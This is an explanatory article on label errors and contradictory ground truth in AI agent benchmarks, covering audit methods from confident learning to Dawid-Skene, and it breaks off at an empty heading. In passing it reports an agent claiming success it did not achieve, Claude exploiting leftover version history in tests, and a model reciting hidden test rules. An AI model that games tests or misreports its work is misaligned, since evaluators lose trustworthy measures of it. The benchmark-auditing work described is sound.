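# Label errors and contradictory ground truth in agentic AI benchmarks

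## What is a success criterion in an agent benchmark, and how can it be wrong?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a command line or a company's database and reading the results. An agent benchmark is a set of these tasks in an environment where the agent can act, with an automatic or human method for marking each attempt pass or fail. Developers report the share of passes as a score, which researchers and buyers use to compare models. A success criterion is the rule that determines whether an attempt passes, and it can be wrong because the people who write it make mistakes.

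In a multiple-choice test, the success criterion is one stored letter per question. If the answer key has B where the right answer is C, a model that answers C loses a point, and fixing the error means changing one letter. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that agent tasks are different in kind. The agent has to complete a job from end to end, and its output is unstructured, such as a code change, an altered database or a written reply. Many sequences of steps can lead to an acceptable result, and the benchmark has to accept all of them.

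### The four parts of an agent task

Success in such a task depends on four parts that must fit together. This division follows *BENCHGUARD* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a tool for auditing agent benchmarks. To illustrate each part, suppose a customer of an online shop bought a kettle for $40 and paid $6 for delivery, and it arrived cracked. The agent must refund the order and tell the customer the amount.

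| Part | What it is | In the refund task |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The text the agent receives, including any policy document it must follow | The customer's message ("Please refund order 1047 and tell me how much I get back") and a shop policy with the line "For damaged goods, refund the item price and the delivery charge" |
| Environment | The data, software and tools the agent works with, and its time and memory limits | A copy of the shop's database, with tools to look up an order, issue a refund and message a customer |
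| Reference solution | The stored answer, action sequence or code change that the benchmark treats as correct | Look up order 1047, refund $46.00, message the customer with the amount |
| Evaluator | The test suite, script, state comparison or model judge that turns an attempt into a verdict | A script that compares the refund table with the one the reference solution produces, then searches the agent's messages for "46.00" |

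The reference solution and the evaluator together make up the ground truth, which determines what counts as success. The verdict is the pass or fail that the benchmark records for one attempt. Names vary in the literature. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the reference solution the oracle and lists time and memory budgets as a fifth part.

The refund task resembles those in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, but is simpler. In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to return a water bottle. The attempt passes only if the database ends up with exactly that return in it and the agent's messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The benchmark calculates the result as r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1, so the attempt fails if either check fails.

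Part of the criterion checks the database because an agent's own account of its work is weak evidence that it did the work. The trajectory (the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and observations) may end with a confirmation even when the task failed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that reports booking a flight, where the evaluation should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

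### Breaking the parts one at a time

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revised set of coding tasks, defines a valid task as one in which every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. A task can miss this strict standard through a false failure, which is a fail verdict on an attempt that did the task, or a false pass, which is a pass verdict on an attempt that did not. Many sources call these false negatives and false positives, respectively.

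An instruction can leave out something the agent needs. Without the policy line about delivery, an agent that reads "refund order 1047" refunds the $40 price of the kettle and tells the customer so, as plenty of real shops would. The script checks for $46.00, so the result is a false failure. An instruction can also contain too much. If the customer's message ends with "that should be 46.00", an agent can pass without opening the policy. The pass is not strictly false, since the agent refunded the right amount, but the task is easier than its author intended.

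The environment can also make a result misleading. Suppose the refund tool queues payments and writes them to the table a minute later, after the script has run. An agent that did everything right would then fail. If order 1047 is missing from the database copy, no agent can issue the refund, so a fail is accurate but isn't evidence about the agent. Environments can produce false passes too. If nobody resets the database between attempts, the $46.00 refund from the previous attempt is still in the table, and an agent that merely writes "46.00 is on its way" passes. Anthropic reports a related problem in some internal tests, where its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history left by earlier attempts.

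A mistake in the reference solution can produce both kinds of error at once. Suppose the author types a refund of $64.00 instead of $46.00, and the script takes its expected values from that solution. The script will then fail an agent that correctly refunds $46 and pass one that overpays the customer by $18.

An evaluator can be too narrow or too loose. An agent that writes "$46" fails the search for "46.00". Anthropic describes a real grader with a similar fault, which rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The search for "46.00" is also too loose, because an agent that issues the right refund but promises the customer $146.00 passes, as "146.00" contains "46.00". Without the database comparison, an agent could even pass by refunding nothing and writing a message that includes "46.00". Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their own evaluator can pass an agent that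 issues a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires. They accept this because the check is fast and objective.

In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) logged 28 evaluator defects while building a benchmark of software-restoration tasks. Of these, 24 caused correct work to be rejected and two caused incorrect work to be accepted. The count may understate defects of the second kind, because people tend to recheck a fail on a task that a strong agent should manage but usually don't recheck a pass.

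### Wrong, underdetermined or contradictory

A false failure looks the same in a results table whatever caused it. The repair depends on the cause.

The $64.00 slip is a *label error*, meaning a ground truth that is wrong under every reasonable reading of the instruction. Nothing in the customer's message or the policy could lead a careful reader to $64. It can be repaired by correcting the stored value and rescoring the stored attempts against it, without running the agent again.

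The missing delivery line makes this an *underdetermined task*, one where the instruction leaves several answers defensible but the ground truth accepts only one. Yao and colleagues had to guard against this when writing their tasks. If the script for the simulated customer left out the preferred payment method, the customer might answer differently on each attempt, which would change the final database. They revised each script until they believed only one outcome was possible, and they ran every retail task more than 40 times to look for tasks with suspiciously low success rates.

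The task's author can repair the refund task by restoring the policy line or by making the evaluator accept both $40 and $46. Restoring the line keeps the task a test of whether the agent reads and applies the policy, but it changes what the agent sees, so the old attempts no longer count. Accepting both amounts only requires rescoring the old attempts, but the task no longer tests the delivery rule. In their benchmark, Liu and colleagues likewise rescore if the specification is unchanged and run the agents again if it gained information.

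In practice, repairs often add the missing requirement to the instruction. In one task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the evaluator required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instruction didn't mention this. Buchanan and colleagues describe a repair that added the restriction to the instruction. Dan and colleagues limit such additions. Under their rule, an instruction must state any behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution implements it. They discarded tasks where a test checked only how the reference code was written, because stating the requirement would have given the solution away.

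If the policy line were "Delivery charges are non-refundable" and the ground truth stayed at $46, the task would have a *contradictory ground truth*, meaning success criteria that conflict with the instruction or policy, or with the criteria of another task. An agent that obeyed the policy would fail. Adding a sentence to the instruction to justify the $46 would not help, because that sentence would contradict the policy. Somebody with authority over the task has to decide which rule holds and change whatever conflicts with it. Two tasks can also contradict each other. If the ground truth is a refund without delivery in the kettle task and a refund with delivery in a cracked-teapot task under the same policy, no agent that applies a single rule can pass both.

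Anthropic describes a contradiction in several tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. The instruction was to optimise to a stated score threshold, but the grading required a score above it. Models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it. Dan and colleagues corrected faulty instructions and discarded tasks with faulty tests, such as one where the instruction specified one type of input and the test supplied another.

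The distinction between a label error and a contradiction is a fine one, since $64 also conflicts with the policy. In practice, nobody would defend $64, whereas someone might have deliberately written either "with delivery" or "without delivery" as a rule. Anthropic suggests that in a good task, two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict, and this test helps to sort the cases. If two shop managers saw the instruction but not the ground truth, they would agree on $46 in the case of the typing slip, and the stored answer would differ from theirs. They may well disagree in the case of the missing line. They would agree again, on $40, in the case of the contradictory policy, so their agreement alone does not separate a contradiction from a slip. Someone also has to find out where the stored $46 came from.

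A *broken task* has a defect so serious that the task's verdict does not show whether the agent did the work. The term describes severity and can apply to any of the cases above. A script that mishandles "$46" might spoil only an occasional verdict if nearly every agent writes the cents, while a stored answer of $64.00 spoils nearly all of them.

### Misleading scores from sound criteria

Three other problems can make a benchmark's score misleading even when its ground truth is flawless, and they are easy to confuse with the defects above.

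A model can pass a benchmark's tests because it was trained on the test material. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) compares this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one of whom had the answer key beforehand. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports signs of this in an agent. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, an automatic judge checked whether the model Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden test rules that appeared neither in its instructions nor in any earlier tool output. The judge flagged 9 tasks, against 1 for the model's predecessor. Another probe used a task that asks for a harmonisation in the style of Bach but doesn't specify vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks.

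Liu and colleagues stress that contamination and bad grading are separate risks, because a model may never have seen a task and still receive the wrong verdict. But the two can interact. An agent that has memorised the refund task's answer will refund $46 whether or not the policy covers delivery, and its passes would make an underdetermined task look well specified.

Chance is another cause. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of their agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-screened coding tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Averaging over more runs makes the score more precise, but it doesn't remove the error caused by a stored answer of $64.00, which fails the correct agent every time.

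Finally, a benchmark can measure the wrong skill. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure. One of its examples is a no-calculator mathematics exam with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict performance on larger numbers. Likewise, two hundred refund tasks with one item per order could all have correct verdicts and still poorly predict how an agent handles discounts and split payments. Fixing that benchmark would require writing different tasks, because the verdicts are already correct.

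### Why authors miss the defects

The person who writes an agent task has usually solved it already, which makes it hard to read the instruction as someone who doesn't know the answer would. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes an experiment in which participants estimated the likelihood of various outcomes of President Nixon's coming visit to the Soviet Union. After learning what had happened, they misremembered their earlier estimates as closer to the real outcome. Tu and colleagues think the same bias, together with a tendency to fixate on one's own solution, explains many benchmark defects. For example, an author who has always refunded delivery charges reads "refund the order" as including them and doesn't notice that the instruction leaves this unstated. In one biology task they audited, the reference program dropped two samples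 that the instruction never mentioned, and the experts who had reviewed the task did not flag the discrepancy.

The usual safeguard, running the reference solution through the evaluator, is weak against this kind of error. *SkillsBench* (2026), for example, accepts a task only after its reference solution passes. A pass shows that the task is solvable and the script runs, but with $64.00 in both the reference solution and the evaluator, the reference solution still passes. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) documents a real case in which the reference solver came from the same function as the evaluator and had the same error, so it passed the check. The error was found only when three independent agents applied the correct physics and failed. Self-tests can miss errors in AI-written evaluators for the same reason. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined 16 such evaluators that wrongly rejected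 valid solutions, and for half of them, the self-tests had used only solutions that the faulty check allowed.

The first sign of a defect is often a failed attempt, which people naturally take to be the agent's mistake. Liu and colleagues initially blamed the model for 27 of the 28 defects they identified.

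## How are label errors found in ordinary test sets?

Large test sets have too many items to recheck them all, so auditors look for an easy-to-obtain signal that flags likely errors, and people check only the flagged items. Researchers developed most of these signals on ordinary tests, such as sets of labelled images or exam questions, where each item has one stored answer. Errors are easier to define there than in agent tasks, so these tests are a good place to learn how reliable each signal is.

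### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a widely used method for finding label errors in data where each item has one label from a fixed list. An auditor trains a classifier on the existing labels, errors included, and looks for items where the classifier gives a high probability to a label other than the stored one. Most of the method deals with deciding how high that probability must be.

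The auditor needs the stored labels and out-of-sample predicted probabilities, meaning that the classifier never trained on the item it is scoring. Otherwise it might memorise a wrong label and repeat it with confidence. The usual solution is cross-validation, in which the auditor splits the data into, say, four parts, trains a classifier on three, scores the fourth, and repeats until every part has a score.

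Suppose six items carry the label "pass" or "fail", and the classifier gives these probabilities:

| Item | Stored label | p(pass) | p(fail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | pass | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | pass | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| D | fail | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| E | fail | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| F | fail | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Each class gets its own threshold, which is the mean predicted probability of that class among the items that carry its label:

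t_j = (sum of p(j) over items labelled j) / (number of items labelled j)

The average for "pass" is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1)/3 = 0.6, and for "fail" it is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.2)/3 = 0.6. The averages are equal in this example, but in real data they usually differ because classifiers assign higher probabilities to some classes than to others. A probability of 0.6 is much stronger evidence for a class whose members average 0.4 than for one whose members average 0.95.

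The auditor then builds a table of counts called the confident joint. The rows are the stored labels and the columns are the labels the classifier supports. An item goes into the column for class j if its probability for j is at least t_j. If it clears the thresholds for several classes, it goes to the most probable of them. If it clears none, it is not counted.

| | Classifier supports "pass" | Classifier supports "fail" |
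|---|---|---|
| Labelled "pass" | 2 (A and B) | 1 (C) |
| Labelled "fail" | 1 (F) | 2 (D and E) |

As a matrix, this is [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The items off the diagonal, C and F, are the suspected label errors, one in each class.

The next step, calibration, turns these counts into an estimate of how often each stored label occurs with each true label. The auditor scales each row so that it adds up to the number of items with that stored label, then divides every entry by the total number of items. In the example, each row already adds up to 3, so dividing by 6 gives [[1/3, 1/6], [1/6, 1/3]]. By this estimate, a sixth of the items are labeled "pass" but should be "fail", and another sixth are labeled "fail" but should be "pass", so a third of all labels are wrong.

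The scaling changes the estimate when some items stay out of the table. If a seventh item is labelled "pass" with p(pass) = 0.55, the "pass" threshold drops to 0.5875, and the new item clears neither threshold. The "pass" row then counts only three of its four items, so the auditor multiplies it by 4/3. The estimated number of errors rises to 2.33 out of seven, though C and F are still the only items flagged as likely errors.

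Finally, the auditor ranks the suspects so that reviewers can start with the most likely errors. Ranking by margin, lowest first, works well. The margin is the probability of the stored label minus the highest probability of any other label. C has a margin of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and F has 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so C comes first.

### When its assumptions fail

The method assumes that each item has exactly one true label and that the chance of a mislabelling depends only on the true class. Under the second assumption, annotators may confuse leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs, but every leopard picture is equally likely to get the wrong label. In practice, annotators surely make more mistakes on blurry pictures.

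The classifier also has to be good enough. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the confident joint finds exactly the mislabelled items under conditions that allow some error in the classifier's probabilities. Mainly, each predicted probability must fall on the same side of its threshold as the ideal one. In their example, an annotator has labelled a dog as a fox. The ideal probability of "dog" is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, so the method still catches the error if the classifier underestimates the probability by almost 0.1. Annotators must also apply each label at a higher rate to its own class than to any other class.

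To test the method, the team switched 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The confident joint caught 86–88% of the switched labels, and 67–70% of its flags were correct, depending on how the errors were spread across classes. The test favored the method because the switches followed the rule it assumes. People also checked 500 flagged training images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, and found some kind of problem in 58%. Not all of these were plain errors, since some pictures showed several objects and some classes overlapped, such as "tub" and "bathtub".

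An unusual but correctly labelled item can look like an error. In a set of Amazon reviews, the classifier mistook sarcastic one-star reviews for five-star ones. The classifier can also miss real errors, which is harder to notice. If annotators make the same mistake consistently, it can learn the mistake and predict the same wrong labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors flagged by confident learning on CIFAR-10 did not match the ones people recognised.

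### The 2021 audit of ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. They sent the flagged items to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where five workers saw each item with its stored label and the classifier's suggestion. Without knowing which was which, the workers chose one, both or neither. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five chose the stored label. For the two largest sets, workers checked only a sample of the flagged items.

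The audit put the average error rate at 3.3% or more. Rates ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1% in QuickDraw, a set of doodles. In ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers commonly use as a test set, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8%. On average, they confirmed 51% of the flagged labels, with a range from 15% in MNIST to about 90% in AudioSet, a set of sound clips.

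These rates are lower bounds, because the workers saw only flagged items. To check for errors the method had missed, experts reviewed 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images. They spent an average of 67 seconds on each label, compared with the workers' 5, and found problems in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Unflagged images outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one, so the true error rate is probably closer to 20% than to 6%. By that estimate, confident learning had found less than a third of the errors. In more than half of the unflagged images with problems, both labels applied, which the one-true-label assumption rules out.

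The team then checked whether the errors changed which models ranked best. Correcting the ImageNet labels left the overall ranking of 34 image classifiers largely unchanged, but the ranking changed greatly on the 1,428 mislabelled images for which the workers agreed on a replacement label. On these images, NASNet-large fell from first under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first. A likely reason is that larger models also learn the annotators' regular mistakes.

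Mislabelled images of this kind made up only 2.9% of the usable test set, too few to affect the overall ranking. To imitate a noisier test set, the team removed correctly labelled images at random. Once the mislabelled share reached about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. A similar crossover on CIFAR-10, where VGG-11 overtook the larger VGG-19, is based on just 18 images. The ImageNet result is also limited because a ResNet-50 had suggested every replacement label, which may have helped models of the same family. The audit shows that a smaller model can do better on corrected labels, but it is weak evidence about how often that happens.

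### Rereading the questions

Confident learning doesn't suit exam questions. In a multiple-choice test, the questions whose answer is B have nothing else in common, so a classifier can't learn to recognize them. When language models became the main systems being tested, auditors went back to reading questions, and they differed mainly in how they chose which ones to read.

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) drew a random sample of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Fourteen experts examined 100 questions from each subject, 5,700 in all, to produce a dataset called MMLU-Redux. They checked whether the question and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and then whether that option matched the stored answer. More than 9% of the sampled questions had an error. Taking the same number of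 questions from every subject overrepresents small subjects, and the estimated error rate for the full test is 6.49%.

The errors were heavily concentrated in certain subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, and 33 of those had the wrong stored answer. Many faults came from careless copying. Some chemistry questions ran over several lines in the original, and whoever imported them had turned part of the question into option A and dropped option D. An econometrics question referred to "equation 16" without including it. The law questions assumed US law without saying so, which would make some of them underdetermined rather than wrong.

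Unlike any filter, reading a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, because no signal decides which questions the reader sees. But it takes a lot of work, and it leaves few sound questions in the worst subjects. When the faulty virology questions were removed, Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth to joint first among the ten models compared. The paper reports a rise from 16th to first, but the 16th place comes from a leaderboard of more than 50 models. Only 43 sound questions were left, and the ten models' scores correspond to between 37 and 40 correct answers, so the new ranking rests on differences of at most three questions.

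Gema and colleagues also tested whether four models from 2024 could find the faulty questions automatically. The best, Claude 3 Opus, caught 83% of them when given relevant Wikipedia paragraphs. It also flagged many sound questions, and it scored only 42 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, used models to choose which questions people should check. They gave several leading models the questions (or a random subset) from fifteen older benchmarks on which models already scored very well, then inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the answer keys, removed badly written questions, and called the cleaned sets "platinum benchmarks".

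Researchers expected good models to disagree with the stored answer when it is wrong, and with one another when the question is unclear. For instance, one arithmetic question begins "You had 14 bags" and ends by asking how many bags there are, but the stored answer is 2.

Of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 27 (9%) were faulty. In 26 of these, the question was flawed, and in the other, the question was sound but the stored answer was wrong. Of 600 questions from VQA v2.0, which asks about pictures, 352 were removed. These counts are lower bounds, because a faulty question goes undetected if every model gives the stored answer.

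Bad questions accounted for more than half of the models' failures on most of the fifteen benchmarks, but some failures were the models' own mistakes. One question describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink", then asks what "it" was. Most of the models tested in early 2025 chose the pen instead of the coffee. Anyone who had assumed that so many strong models couldn't all be wrong would have changed a question that had nothing wrong with it.

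### Patterns across many models

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), Truong, Tu and colleagues at Stanford began by looking for questions that might be faulty without reading any of them. They started with a grid with a row for each model, a column for each question, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a right or wrong answer.

People usually summarise a row by its average. If that average really captures everything the test measures about a model, and answers to different questions are otherwise independent, the results must follow the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

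P(model i answers question j correctly) = σ(θ_i − z_j)

Here θ_i is the model's ability, z_j is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The formula implies that a more able model is more likely to answer any given question correctly. Correct answers to any two questions should therefore be positively correlated across models, or at worst uncorrelated. A question that weak models tend to get right and strong models tend to get wrong breaks this rule, so its label is suspect.

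The team applied this to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models each. They ranked the questions by their average correlation with all the others and gave the 50 most suspicious in each benchmark to reviewers, including two licensed medical professionals for the medical tests. The reviewers confirmed up to 84% of the suspects. That figure comes from the benchmark where the method worked best, though Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) presents it as the result across all nine.

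A question from AIR-Bench, a safety test, shows how such a pattern arises. The prompt asked, in Australian slang, for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" who runs a technology company, and the test checked whether the model would write a negative stereotype. Models that didn't know "bird" can mean a woman wrote about an actual bird and scored higher.

The method also catches marking faults, which nobody would see by reading the question and its stored answer. In one GSM8K problem the correct total is $7, and the grader rejected "$7.00". The script in the refund task has the same fault, since it searches for "46.00" and rejects "$46". When the Stanford team checked the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 were invalid, and 93% of those were marking faults. OpenAI's o1, given each question with its stored answer and some sample responses, flagged invalid ones with 98% precision. GSM8K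 is easy for such a model, so this result is probably a poor guide to how well it would audit questions at the limit of its ability.

Truong and colleagues show that a sound question can also correlate negatively with the rest of a test if it draws on sufficiently different skills. For example, if most of a test measures arithmetic and one question requires knowledge of Thai law, the models that are best at arithmetic may do worse on that question. The method also needs many different models, since models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. Precision rose with the number and variety of models, and the team recommends using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

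### Repairing an exam that few people can mark

Label errors are harder to find when the questions are at the edge of human expertise. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which are very difficult and cover many academic subjects. Experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted each question eight times, and a second group of experts weighed the evidence. Consistent failure by strong models could trigger another expert review, but the team did not treat agreement between models as proof. For questions that seemed repairable, two independent expert teams proposed corrections and a further group made the final decision.

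The team kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and classed the remaining 689 as uncertain. Some of the revisions changed only the written explanation, which has no effect on a score, so it would be wrong to conclude that only 668 questions worked.

Seven models gained between 7.8 and 11.5 percentage points on the revised exam, and their ranking stayed the same except that one tie was broken. On the items whose question or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. Part of that gain comes from how the items were selected, because disagreement with the models was used to help choose which questions to review more closely. Models also suggested some of the corrections, which may have made the new answers more like those models tend to give, although experts made the final decisions.

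It can be hard to say whether a label is wrong. One corrected question concerned speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to say what share of the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The stored answer was "less than 1", because the two jobs use different hardware routines that round numbers slightly differently. The experts changed this to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. An engineer who had measured the share might still defend the original answer, and on that reading the question did not give enough information to settle the answer.

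The 689 uncertain questions make up more than a quarter of the exam. Many are in physics, engineering and the humanities, where the reviewers often couldn't establish whether the stored answer was right. More checking by the same reviewers would not settle these questions, and experts may disagree about the answers to some of them.

### What carries over to agent tasks

Confident learning works poorly on agentic benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, each with its own reference solution, so no class has enough members to set a threshold. The tasks also have no short list of possible answers to assign probabilities to, because two attempts can differ at every step and both be correct.

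An auditor could instead treat the recorded verdicts as labels, as in the six-item example, and train a classifier to estimate the probability that each trajectory deserved a pass. The arithmetic would work, but the method assumes that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the attempt was correct, and here it also depends on the task. If the kettle task has a stored refund of $64 instead of the correct $46, every correct attempt at it gets the wrong verdict, while correct attempts at other tasks are unaffected. The auditor would also have to keep all attempts at a task in the same fold during cross-validation. Otherwise, the classifier could learn from some of the kettle attempts that a $46 refund fails, and would reproduce the wrong verdicts on the rest.

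The Stanford method is more promising, because it needs only a grid of results by agent and task, and it works however many valid paths a task has. The nine benchmarks it was tested on contained no multi-step agent tasks, so applying it to such tasks is an extrapolation. Suppose a benchmark has a refund task and 20 others, and six agents pass 18, 16, 14, 9, 7 and 5 of the others. On the refund task, the three strongest agents write "$46" and fail, while the three weakest copy "46.00" from the tool's output and pass. The correlation between passing the refund task and passing the others is −0.94, so someone should review the refund task.

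Six agents can provide little more than a hint of a label error, though. If three of the six pass a task for reasons unrelated to ability, they will be the three weakest one time in 20. In a benchmark of 100 such tasks, about five would show this pattern by chance. Running 60 agents through long tasks is expensive, so the signal will remain noisy for many agent benchmarks.

The method also misses the worst label errors. If the stored refund is $64.00, all six agents may fail the task, and no correlation can be computed from a column of zeros. The auditor needs a separate rule for these cases, such as inspecting every task that all the strong agents fail.

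A task that strong agents all fail may be hard rather than broken. For example, a benchmark might have 100 tasks, 10 of them broken. If strong agents all fail 9 of the broken tasks and 18 of the 90 sound ones, 27 tasks are flagged, and only a third of those are broken. If better agents later still fail the 9 broken tasks but only 2 of the sound ones, 9 of the 11 flagged tasks are broken. Shared failure has become a much more reliable sign of error on the same tasks. This helps explain why inspecting every missed question worked so well on the old, easy benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned. On a new and difficult agent benchmark, most failures may be due to the agents' mistakes rather than broken tasks.

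What failing agents did is better evidence of a label error than the fact that they failed. If five agents fail the refund task and all five record a $46 refund in the database, the stored answer of $64 looks wrong. If some refund $40 and others $46, the instruction probably doesn't make clear whether to include the delivery charge. But agents with similar training can make the same mistake, as with the pen and the coffee, so a person still has to work through the policy and decide.

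Someone reviewing an agent task has to check more than the instruction and the reference solution. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction that tells the agent to inspect a project's history with the program git, when git isn't installed. The instruction and the reference solution could both look fine, and the reviewer would find the fault only by opening the environment or reading a trajectory.

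Signals that start from failed attempts also miss false passes. In ImageNet, the expert review implied that most errors were in images the method had not flagged. An agent benchmark needs a similar human review of a random sample of unflagged tasks, including some that every agent passed.

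## What if competent annotators disagree about the right answer?

The audit methods described so far all rely on people to decide whether a ground truth is right. Competent people sometimes disagree, as engineers did when they reviewed the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Suppose the shop's policy doesn't mention delivery charges, and five experienced managers each decide what the refund for the cracked kettle should be. Three choose $46 and two choose $40.

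When five annotators split 3–2 on an item, one view is that there is a single correct answer and their labels are noisy measurements of it, so the auditor should combine them by majority vote or with a statistical model that gives more weight to better annotators. Another view is that some items have several defensible answers, and the split is information about the task that a vote discards. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, calls this spread of plausible answers human label variation and distinguishes it from errors, such as those caused by inattention. Plank admits that telling the two apart is still an open problem.

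### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

A common first step is to measure how often two annotators agree. Two people who guess will agree some of the time, so Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the share of items on which the two agree. C is the share on which they would agree if each gave out labels at random, at their own usual rates. Suppose two reviewers mark 100 attempts:

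| | Reviewer 2: pass | Reviewer 2: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1: pass | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Reviewer 1: fail | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 80 of the 100 attempts, so A = 0.80. By chance, both would say "pass" 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the time and "fail" 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time, so C = 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.6, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

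Kappa can be low even when annotators usually agree. Suppose two reviewers grade 100 attempts. Both pass 90, and each passes five that the other fails, so their observed agreement, A, is 0.90. But each reviewer passes 95% of the attempts, so the agreement expected by chance, C, is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is −0.05. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) uses the same arithmetic to argue that good labels don't require a high kappa. Kappa can also be high when labels are wrong, because annotators who make the same mistake still agree.

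Kappa also pools all the items. The 20 disagreements in the table could be slips on 20 different tasks, or they could come from ten attempts at each of two tasks with unclear instructions. Kappa is 0.6 in both cases, so an auditor has to look at the disagreements task by task.

### Weighing annotators by skill

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a model for medical records, where doctors may record different answers about a patient and nobody knows the true one. In the model, each annotator has a set of error rates, which give the chance of each answer for each true label. Neither the error rates nor the true labels are known, so the method starts with a guess at one, uses it to estimate the other, and then alternates between the two.

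Passonneau and Carpenter work through the first half of this cycle with three annotators and two labels. In terms of agent attempts, suppose that one attempt in five deserves a pass and that the reviewers have these habits:

| Reviewer | Passes good attempts | Passes bad attempts | Mark on this attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | pass |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | pass |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | fail |

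The vote is two to one for a pass. To weigh the marks, multiply how common each true label is by the chance of these three marks given that label:

- If the attempt is good: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- If the attempt is bad: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

Dividing each number by their sum gives an 11% chance that the attempt is good and an 89% chance that it is bad. The majority is probably wrong, because most attempts are bad and the first two reviewers often pass bad ones.

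The second half of the cycle updates the error rates. This attempt counts as 0.11 of a good attempt and 0.89 of a bad one, so it adds 0.89 to the first reviewer's tally of bad attempts passed. After doing this for every attempt, the auditor recalculates the error rates and the share of good attempts, uses them to update the probable labels, and repeats the cycle until the estimates stabilize. A reviewer who passes 90% of attempts regardless of quality eventually has no influence on the labels.

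This works well if every item has one true label, as the model assumes. Now suppose the five managers mark 30 orders. The policy clearly allows a delivery refund on ten and clearly rules it out on another ten, and all five managers follow it. The policy doesn't cover the last ten, and on those the same three managers always grant the refund while the other two always refuse.

A majority vote records "refund delivery" for all ten unclear orders, so the answer key doesn't distinguish them from the clear ones. If the Dawid-Skene model starts from the vote shares, its probability that a delivery refund is due on an unclear order rises from 60% to 87% after one cycle and 99.6% after two. By the end, the two dissenting managers also appear to be wrong on half of the orders where a delivery refund is due, though neither made a mistake on any order that the policy settles.

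### Does disagreement go away with more people or more context?

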